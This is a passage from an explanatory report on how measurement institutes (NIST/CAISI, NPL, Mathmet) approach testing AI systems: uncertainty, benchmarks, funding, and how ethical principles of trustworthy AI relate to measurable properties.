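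One view from within Mathmet, given in a survey for the first edition, was that the benefits of AI for metrology were unclear. Another was that measurement uncertainty did not seem to be limiting AI's development, since developers can train a system to tolerate some uncertainty. That may be true of development, but users such as the battery's operator still need to know how far an estimate could be wrong.

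### CAISI's open questions

CAISI's research plan starts from models that can attempt almost any task. Keller, Steed and Bergman list 21 open questions in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*. They describe the list as an initial selection and give no dates or budget.

Eleven of the questions concern validity. People often claim that a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured only its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems. The engineers in the scatterometry example can simulate a pattern of known width, but nobody can build a language model with a known amount of mathematical reasoning. CAISI therefore has to ask how evaluators should define such an ability before asking how accurately they measure it. Mathmet has a milder form of this problem. Heidenreich and colleagues acknowledge that the right output for a machine-learning model is often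 unknown except in simple cases.

One of CAISI's examples is the productivity gained from AI. Suppose a team of programmers completes 100 tasks a week without an AI assistant and 130 with one, but 26 of the 130 are repairs to the assistant's earlier work. Productivity has risen by 30 per cent if repairs count as completed tasks and by 4 per cent if they don't. Both counts are exact, so a larger sample would not settle which one to use. Other questions in this group include how to detect test questions in a model's training data, when one AI system can reliably test another, and whether a model's internal activity can provide better evidence than its outputs alone.

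Six questions are about interpreting results. CAISI asks how to express uncertainty, compare models, combine different evaluations and report them. It also asks what baseline to use, since many evaluations do not show how well people do without AI or with its help. An AI that finds 82 per cent of cancers on mammograms is impressive if radiologists find 70 per cent of the same ones, but not if they find 90. The baseline is also uncertain. If radiologists find 78 of 100 cancers, the 95 per cent margin of error is about ±8 points, which is too wide to show that an AI that finds 82 per cent is better.

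The remaining four questions concern measurement in the field. CAISI wants reproducible experiments on how AI changes outcomes over time, for example whether it helps people carry out realistic laboratory biology. It also wants to measure the causal effect of safeguards, track long exchanges between people and AI, and involve users and the public in evaluation. A related question, listed under validity, is how well tests before release predict performance, risks and impacts afterwards. This may be the most important question on the list, because the tests are of limited use to a buyer if they predict these poorly. Researchers need outcome data to answer it, and companies keep much of that data private.

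### NPL's five principles

NPL's staff helped to write Mathmet's agenda, but the institute's own plans now extend well beyond it. Wright, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Getting the Measure of AI*, summarise a meeting that NPL held in October 2025 with experts from government, industry and universities. Hoffmann, in *Getting the Measure of AI*, an article with the same title, gives the report's five principles:

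1. Communication, education and standards should make AI understandable to people in different professions.
2. Checks should depend on what a system is for and what could happen if it fails.
3. Metrics should cover whole systems and their effects in the world, not just models.
4. Systems need transparency, explainability and clear accountability.
5. Evaluation should continue throughout a system's life, with a record of what happened and a way to act on it.

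These principles describe a good programme, but someone still has to turn each into a test. The third is the hardest for a measurement institute. A hospital could judge software that reads mammograms by the number of cancers found early, the number of unnecessary biopsies, or the hours radiologists work. Each is a different measurand, and all depend on the staff as well as the software. Mathmet's roadmap mostly leaves out such socio-technical questions.

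### The Centre for AI Measurement

The UK government is funding NPL to work on such tests. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's contract notice *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), NPL received a contract worth £10.5 million before tax by direct award, without a competition. The contract runs from April 2026 to March 2030. NPL must set up a centre of excellence to speed up the creation of AI testing tools, and research evaluation with a focus on highly capable systems, an area CAISI also works on. It must also help companies develop and validate products for AI assurance, which means checking AI systems and providing evidence about them, and share knowledge in the UK and abroad.

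NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the programme for an event on 10 November 2026, includes a talk entitled "From frameworks to protocols" and another on protocols in action. James Adams, who works on NPL's face recognition tests, was due to give the first talk. A framework might advise a hospital to test the robustness of an AI system that reads mammograms, while a protocol would specify details such as the scanners and the cut-off, so that two laboratories could compare their results. NPL's face recognition tests already come close to this, because two companies' algorithms searched the same photographs.

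The Centre had not yet settled its priorities a few weeks before the launch. *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026) describes a call for evidence, which closed on 9 October, to help NPL decide which testing problems to tackle first. Consulting users is sensible, since the Centre could otherwise write protocols that nobody needs. But the four-year contract was already six months old, and a protocol needs trials in several laboratories before anyone can rely on it.

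### Which questions have an answer

The institutes have made the most progress on questions that statisticians could answer with existing mathematics:

| Question | Furthest result so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| How do errors in new inputs affect a trained model's estimate? | NPL's formulas for several kinds of model | Usable method |
| How do errors in training data affect it? | Errors-in-variables models from PTB and NPL | Usable method, mostly for specialists |
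| How uncertain is a benchmark score? | NIST's AI 800-3 | Usable method |
| Do explanation methods find the right features? | PTB's artificial images | Usable test, but no standard measure of explainability |
| How uncertain is a label? | NPL's proposed extension of the GUM | Proposal |
| How should evaluators run and report a benchmark? | NIST's AI 800-2 | Draft |
| How should an organisation test a system in its own setting? | NIST's TEVV-Athlon, after the ARIA pilot | Draft |
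| How uncertain is the output of a generative model? | A Mathmet milestone for 2028–33 | Neither |
| Do tests before release predict results in use? | A question on CAISI's list | Neither |

A method is "usable" here if a competent analyst could apply it now, even if it does not suit every system. For example, NPL's formulas work for simple neural networks, and AI 800-3 cannot make a benchmark's questions representative. The two questions with neither a method nor a draft matter a great deal to people who use chatbots and agents.

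NPL's *The Future of Metrology* (Brown, Bunch and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open question whether assuring AI will require new approaches to traceability, beyond the institute's traditional chain of references. It notes that for some new technologies, confidence comes from agreed written performance standards instead of a direct link to an SI unit. Protocols could serve as those standards for AI. But the institutes would have to make clear what kind of traceability they were claiming, because Mathmet's agenda uses the word for both a chain of calibrations and a record of how developers built a model.

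### Money, skills and time

The Centre's contract provides about £2.6 million a year. If a scientist costs £130,000 a year with overheads, that would pay for about 20 people and nothing else. Computing is expensive too. If the Centre ran each of ten AI agents five times on each of 100 tasks, at £200 a run, it would spend £1 million, or nearly two-fifths of a year's budget. The results would be out of date once the developers released new versions.

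ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* reports that the Centre is part of an £11 million fund for AI assurance, so its contract appears to account for most of that money. By comparison, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announces up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments for a laboratory that will use AI to protect the UK from biological threats. The Centre and the laboratory have different purposes, but the larger figure shows how much the government can raise for AI work it considers urgent.

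Mathmet's position is less secure. Heidenreich and colleagues recommend identifying funding for the research as the first step, and EURAMET's *Strategic Agenda* lists "sustainable funding streams" for members among the network's aims. Dependence on separately funded projects would help to explain why so much of the progress comes from two medical projects. If nobody funds a project on language models, the milestones for that work could easily be delayed.

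Skills are also scarce. Neural networks are often strongly nonlinear and have many related inputs, so their users may need the Monte Carlo method and techniques that handle several quantities at once. Klauenberg and colleagues found 15 European courses on uncertainty whose audience included staff of measurement institutes. Thirteen taught the law of propagation of uncertainty, seven taught Monte Carlo, and only three taught either method for several quantities at once. One of the six courses for legal metrology covered Monte Carlo. Outside the institutes, techUK's *One year on* reports that the UK's AI assurance sector has no agreed competency framework and no professional body to set standards.

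Better training might also reduce the demand for complicated methods. The European network for climate and ocean observation told Mathmet that some scientists use neural networks where ordinary regression would work and make the uncertainty easier to calculate.

The institutes admit they are struggling to keep up. Brown and colleagues see "a real risk" that organisations will deploy new measurement technologies without validating them properly. Hoffmann writes that the gap between cutting-edge research and trustworthy technology is growing. Heidenreich and colleagues, citing a German discussion paper, share Zeuner and Couvreur's concern that standards develop too slowly for AI.

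The delay matters more for some products than for others. A statistical method such as the one in AI 800-3 will still work for next year's models, so it can take two years to develop and still be useful. A public benchmark has to be replaced regularly. The Princeton study of reliability covered 15 models that three companies released in about two and a half years, half the length of one phase of Mathmet's roadmap. On present evidence, the institutes can keep pace in statistics but not in reference data, protocols or formal standards, which need repeated updates and agreement between many organisations.

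Under the roadmap, uncertainty methods for generative models are due in 2028 at the earliest, although its 2026 revision already used one such model, Google's Gemini, to compare eight other metrology networks' agendas with Mathmet's. The roadmap leaves guidance on AI in the GUM to a "more distant future", after extensions on subjects such as Bayesian methods and comparisons between laboratories. Until then, a calibration laboratory that uses a neural network must state an uncertainty under rules written for models that people understand.

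## Measured properties and ethical principles compared

Ethical principles for trustworthy AI came before most of the institutes' work. The European Commission's expert group and the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, published their principles in 2019. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, followed in 2021. All three started from what people are owed, while the institutes start from what a laboratory can test. Both approaches use words such as fairness and accountability, but they often require different evidence.

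### Three sets of principles

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI presented its guidelines in April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. According to *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), an official Commission summary, trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines set seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

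Technical robustness and safety, which includes accuracy and reliability, is the requirement closest to the institutes' work. Societal and environmental well-being is the furthest, because it extends to future generations and other living beings. A hospital could measure the electricity its mammogram-reading software uses, but that would cover only a small part of the requirement.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its five principles are inclusive growth and well-being; respect for the rule of law and human rights, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The recommendation is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to implement it. It also encourages them to develop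 internationally comparable indicators of progress, which would measure countries rather than AI systems.

UNESCO's recommendation has four values, beginning with human rights and dignity, and ten principles. It treats trustworthiness as an outcome of putting the principles into practice, so a developer cannot simply build it into a product. UNESCO also says that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that people should not, as a rule, hand over life and death decisions to it.

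### What would count as accountability

Suppose software misses a cancer on a woman's mammogram, and so does the radiologist who relied on it. Accountability then means something different in each text:

| Text | What it calls for | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC's 2020 definition | Actions that someone can trace to a single entity | Logs that show which version and which person produced each result |
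| EU expert group | Systems that auditors can examine, and accessible redress | An audit, and records of what happened to patients who complained |
| OECD | People who answer for the system's proper functioning, keep records and manage risks throughout its life | Named staff with defined duties, and records complete enough to answer an inquiry |
| UNESCO | Responsibility that always rests with people or legal entities, with oversight and protection for whistle-blowers | Contracts that assign responsibility, impact assessments, and evidence of how employers treated staff who reported problems |

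Testers can measure what the ISO/IEC definition describes by drawing 300 results at random and trying to establish which image, software version, cut-off and radiologist produced each one. If they succeed for 294, the rate is 98 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about ±1.6 points. The OECD calls such record-keeping "traceability", though it is a history of the result rather than a chain of calibrations.

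Redress is not a property of the software. A hospital with no complaints office offers its patients no redress, even if it uses the same product as a hospital that has one. Testers can still measure redress, but they have to specify the hospital when they define the measurand.

Evaluators can also easily choose a misleading metric for redress. Suppose software contributed to missed cancers in 100 women, but the hospital told only 12 of them that it had used AI. All 12 complained and received a reply within 30 days. The share of complaints answered on time would be 100 per cent, but this figure would leave out the 88 women who did not know they had grounds to complain.

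PANELFIT's *Ethical principles*, guidance from a European research project, includes protection for whistle-blowers and for trade unions and other organisations that report legitimate concerns. This protection is hard to measure by counting reports, because a year without any may mean that the system is working well or that staff are afraid to speak up. An auditor would need to interview staff in confidence.

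Compensating the woman would not settle the matter either, because a hospital could pay her and change nothing. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* separates liability, which concerns legal consequences, from accountability, which includes explaining a decision and acting to get a better outcome next time.

Someone also has to decide who should be held responsible for the mistake. Adel and colleagues list four candidates for large language models: the developers, the organisations that adapt the model, its users, and the people who receive what the users produce. They cite an argument for regulating mainly the users and the organisations that adapt the model, because developers cannot foresee every use. A test can show that the software performed worse than its supplier promised, or that the hospital used an unsuitable scanner, but it takes a contract or a law to make either of them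 responsible.

### Checking a principle without a test

Engineers often object that nobody can check a principle that has no test. For example, the EU group says that developers must avoid unfair bias, but fairness criteria can conflict. Both the developer of COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, and its critics could have claimed that this requirement supported them.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI tried to make its requirements more practical with a checklist, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020). Developers use it to evaluate their own systems, so the people answering the questions have an interest in the result. In the list's 2019 pilot version, which *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI* reproduces, the group warned that compliance with the list "is not evidence of legal compliance". One question in the pilot version is whether developers have a mechanism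 for identifying trade-offs, and a company could answer yes whether it had a careful procedure or only a one-page form.

However, some principles can be applied without a metric. An inspector only has to check whether a city runs a social scoring scheme to know whether it breaks UNESCO's rule against them. Making the scheme more accurate would not bring it into line with the rule. The EU's AI Act later turned a version of this principle into law by banning some kinds of social scoring.

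A claim can include a number and still be impossible to check. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated*, researchers who reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models found that many had unclear definitions or weak analytical methods. If nobody has defined what a "safety" benchmark means by safety, buyers can learn little from a company's score of 90 per cent on it.

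The engineers' objection is therefore valid for broad requirements that a company uses to vouch for its own product, but not for principles that forbid a use outright. Much the same objection applies to vague benchmarks.

### The values inside a measurement

Critics of the institutes reply that measurement is not neutral, because someone has to choose the measurand, the population and the threshold. The choice of threshold shows this most clearly. Suppose software gives each mammogram a probability p of cancer, and the hospital considers a missed cancer m times as bad as an unnecessary recall. To minimise the expected harm, it should recall a woman when

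p × m > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + m)

If m is 50, the hospital should recall every woman whose probability is above about 2 per cent. If m is 200, the threshold falls to about 0.5 per cent. Experiments on the software cannot show whether m should be 50 or 200, because the right value depends on how people weigh a late diagnosis against the anxiety and biopsies that follow a false alarm.

The population tested matters in the same way. Software might find 84 per cent of cancers in women aged 50 to 70 but only 65 per cent in women in their forties, whose breast tissue is usually denser. If the test includes only the older group, the published figure is correct for that group, but younger women cannot tell from it that the software misses more cancers in women their age.

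In March 2026, eighteen civil rights and civil society organisations commented on AI 800-2, NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks. One of them, the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), had tested whether language models steer home buyers towards different areas because of race. According to NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the test showed that the highest-stakes decisions come at the start, when evaluators define what to measure and why.

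Suppose evaluators score a model on whether the houses it recommends exist and fit the buyer's budget, and it gets 95 per cent for both Black and white buyers. The model could get these scores even if 60 per cent of the houses it showed white buyers were near good schools, compared with only 35 per cent of those it showed Black buyers. A larger sample or a better confidence interval would not reveal this difference, because the evaluators never measured location.

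The coalition wants NIST to recommend tests for disparate treatment and disparate impact for any system that will affect housing, lending, employment, health care or similar matters. It also asks for benchmarks specific to these fields, results for each legally protected group, monitoring after release, and advice on how to respond when evaluations reveal harm. Legal and compliance staff would help set the objectives.

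Some of its advice comes from practical experience. When NFHA used automatic scoring, people who checked the raw data found invented answers and faulty prompts that the scoring had missed. NFHA also found that a test can stop working when a company withdraws the language model used as the grader.

The letter gives no figures from the housing test, so readers cannot judge how large the steering was or how much the automatic scoring missed. The coalition also wants NIST to "require" several practices, although NIST is not a regulator and AI 800-2 is voluntary. The letter's main point doesn't depend on these details, because any test that leaves out location will miss steering by location.

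The test for disparate treatment needs adjustment for language models, because their answers vary at random. Suppose testers send 200 pairs of requests that differ only in the buyer's name, and the model recommends different areas in 30 per cent of the pairs. If its recommendations also differ in 28 per cent of pairs with the same name, nearly all the variation is random. A consistent pattern, such as recommending poorer areas to Black buyers, would be much better evidence of discrimination.

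A measurement that depends on a value judgement can still be objective once people have made that judgement. Two hospitals that disagree about m can agree on the software's sensitivity and false positive rate at every threshold, and each can then choose its own. A good specification also makes the judgement visible. Patients can more easily object to a test that covers only women aged 50 to 70 than to a promise of "beneficence".

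### Whether a machine can be trustworthy

Some philosophers think "trustworthy AI" is a mistake, because only agents can deserve trust. They often use the distinction between trust and reliance in Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Immanuel Kant's neighbours could tell the time by his regular walks. If he slept in one day, they might be disappointed, but they could not say he had betrayed them, because they had only relied on his habits. For Baier, trust also involves depending on another person's goodwill, and mammogram software has no goodwill towards patients.

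Mark Ryan applies this kind of argument to AI in *In AI We Trust* (2020). Some accounts of trust require the trusted party to be able to act from feeling, and others require it to be responsible for what it does. Ryan argues that AI meets neither condition. On a third account, trusting something only means expecting, on good evidence, that it will perform. AI can meet that condition, but Ryan calls this reliance rather than trust.

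Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and member of the EU's expert group, made a similar objection when the guidelines came out. He called trustworthy AI a marketing story and argued that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, but he still considered the guidelines the best in the world. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had already rejected the term in its comments on the draft, titled *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*.

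Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion defend the term in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023). They argue that an artefact can have obligations that come from its function, even if it has no intentions. Software whose function is to find cancers ought to find them, and it is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to do so. This account suits measurement, because testers can estimate how reliably a system performs its function. But it also implies that spyware that never fails to copy its victim's messages is highly trustworthy, unless the account limits which functions count. ISO/IEC's definition, which refers to stakeholders' expectations, has a similar problem if only the spyware's buyers are consulted as stakeholders.

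This dispute would not change any test result, since the software's sensitivity would still be 82 per cent if the institutes replaced "trustworthiness" with "grounds for reliance". The choice of word matters more after a failure. People who say that the software betrayed a patient's trust may not ask who chose it, who set the cut-off and who ignored the warnings. UNESCO's rule that responsibility always rests with people or legal entities avoids this problem, whichever side is right about the word.

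### When the convenient number takes over

Another objection is that people come to care about whatever they can count. *Measuring up*, published in May 2026 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, studies this problem in assessments of whether AI makes public services more productive. People who test AI for trustworthiness also have to choose between convenient numbers and important ones.

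The UK government estimates possible savings and productivity gains of up to £45 billion a year. Markson (2026), in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*, reports that an institute found most studies measure time or cost savings without examining effects on services, fairness or workers' well-being. Many also leave out part of the technology's lifetime cost.

Some of the methods are biased towards positive results. *Measuring up* (Parker, 2026), an article about the study by one of the institute's directors, describes surveys that ask workers how much time AI saved them but do not let them answer that a task took longer. Suppose AI saves one worker 30 minutes a day, saves another 10, and slows two others by 20 minutes each. The average saving is zero. If the two who lost time can only answer "none", the survey reports an average saving of 10 minutes. Across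 100,000 staff who work seven and a half hours a day, the survey would overstate the time saved by the equivalent of about 2,200 people's work.

Other studies use a language model to assess which tasks language models can do. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls this circular because AI systems are used to assess their own capabilities, according to Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings*. A metrologist would object that the model's assessments are not checked against an independent reference.

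Even an accurately measured time saving may not benefit the public, because the same saving can lead to different outcomes. In the institute's small study, social workers thought that transcription software could give them more time with the people they help. Some managers implied that they might use the time to increase caseloads. Parker points out that larger caseloads could still raise productivity, but could lower it if stressed staff left or worked less carefully.

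However, the institute recommends improving measurement rather than reducing it. It advises reporting ranges instead of single figures, checking workers' estimates against observation, tracking error rates and service quality, and following projects for longer. A national measurement institute would probably agree with all of this. Parker also cites the UK's Office for National Statistics as an example of better practice, because it considers both how many knee operations hospitals perform and how well the patients do.

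The objection is strongest where no measurable quantity is a reasonable substitute for what people care about. Testers can add patients' outcomes to a count of operations, but they would find it much harder to quantify whether a pupil feels respected by a school. If a buyer ignores the pupil's experience because it has no number, the effect is the same as scoring it zero.

### What AI ethics researchers measure

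In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined papers from two leading conferences on AI ethics, AIES and FAccT. They found 241 items from 2018 to 2025 that contained the word "trustworthiness", set aside 6 extended abstracts, and screened the remaining 235. They kept 43 papers that contributed to understanding the trustworthiness of a system and excluded those that only said it was important.

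Three researchers first classified a quarter of the papers independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then discussed their differences and revised the classifications, which raised the figure to 0.91. The higher figure shows that they reached a consensus, but not that other researchers would classify the papers the same way.

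Of the 43 papers, 34 had no explicit method of verification or validation. (The discussion later gives the share as "nearly half", but 34 of 43 is 79 per cent.) Surveys, the most common method in the other nine, can show whether people find a system trustworthy but not whether they are right. Mehrotra and colleagues also found that researchers often confused trust with trustworthiness, for example by measuring how often people agreed with an AI system's answers, which people may do even when the answers are wrong.

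Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that the field puts too much weight on technical attributes such as reliability and robustness, but their own counts give this only limited support. Transparency appeared in 21 of the papers, and accountability and explainability in 12 each, while robustness appeared in 4 and reliability and safety in 3 each. The evidence for a lack of validation is stronger than the evidence for too much weight on technical attributes. The sample covers only two conferences, so it does not show how engineers or the institutes work.

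The review adds an argument for independent testing. Some researchers assume that companies will tell users honestly about a system's limits, but a company that does so may lose sales, whereas national measurement institutes have no such product to sell. Mehrotra and colleagues also propose that patients, job applicants and others affected by a system should help decide what counts as success. Rural clinics, for example, might care most about whether medical software works offline, while a large hospital might want it to fit its existing systems.

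They also describe trustworthiness as a contested concept that people with power can shape. This applies to companies and to governments, including those that fund measurement institutes.

### How far the institutes go

The institutes do not all treat ethics alike. In 2024 Adel and colleagues, at NPL, called ethical issues "of prime importance" but chose not to discuss them further. Their paper describes explainability, fairness and accountability as ethical issues, yet it reviews many technical methods for explainability. It therefore covers some properties that matter ethically but leaves out ethical arguments, such as those about who is entitled to an explanation. By March 2026 NPL had gone further, and the principles Hoffmann presents include accountability and measuring AI's effects in the world.

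NIST took a broader view from the start, describing all the characteristics of trustworthy AI in its risk framework as socio-technical. Measurement is only one of the framework's four functions. The others are governing (which includes documenting who is responsible for what), mapping the context and its risks, and managing those risks. A hospital that followed the whole framework would therefore have to address some of the institutional questions about accountability that the EU group and the OECD raise.

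This breadth leaves a national framework open to political change when it covers subjects such as diversity or the environment, whereas people can debate a formula for uncertainty on technical grounds.

### The instruction to revise NIST's framework

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST has not finished the revision, so the January 2023 version is still current.

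It is unclear how much the revision will change what people measure. The 2023 version advises organisations to prioritise diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce that manages AI risks. The instruction clearly covers this advice, which concerns staffing. The framework also advises organisations to assess the environmental impact of AI models. NIST might have to remove this advice, or it might keep it, arguing that electricity and water use matter for other reasons. A third passage recommends evaluating fairness and bias, which the instruction does not mention by name. NIST could keep tests of error rates for different groups and still comply.

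NIST's framework is voluntary, and anyone can measure a property whether or not the framework lists it. But many organisations use the framework to decide what to ask of their suppliers. If NIST removes a property, fewer buyers will ask about it, and fewer suppliers will pay to test for it.

A year earlier, in May 2024, the OECD had moved in the opposite direction. Its members, including the United States, revised their principles to add more on misinformation and an explicit reference to environmental sustainability. Both changes came from governments' different views of which harms mattered, not from new discoveries about how to measure AI.

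The US government has also added values of its own, so it still wants political content measured, but not the same content as before. In the same month as the action plan, an executive order told federal agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and are ideologically neutral. Like fairness, neutrality needs a measurand, so someone has to choose the political questions, decide what a neutral answer to each would be, and set how much bias is too much. The action plan also directs CAISI to test Chinese models for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, which it did in its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models.

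The civil rights coalition is asking NIST, a federal agency, to recommend tests for disparate impact. An executive order of April 2025 makes that request harder to grant, because it told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. NIST could adopt the coalition's practical advice on human checks and replacement graders without entering the dispute over disparate impact, but the coalition considers the choice of what to measure more important.

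Statistical methods are easier to protect from such changes than lists of topics are. The formulas in AI 800-3 work for any set of questions, so a later government could apply them to properties that this one leaves out. But if nobody records how the systems of 2026 treat different groups before companies withdraw them, no later test can recover the results.
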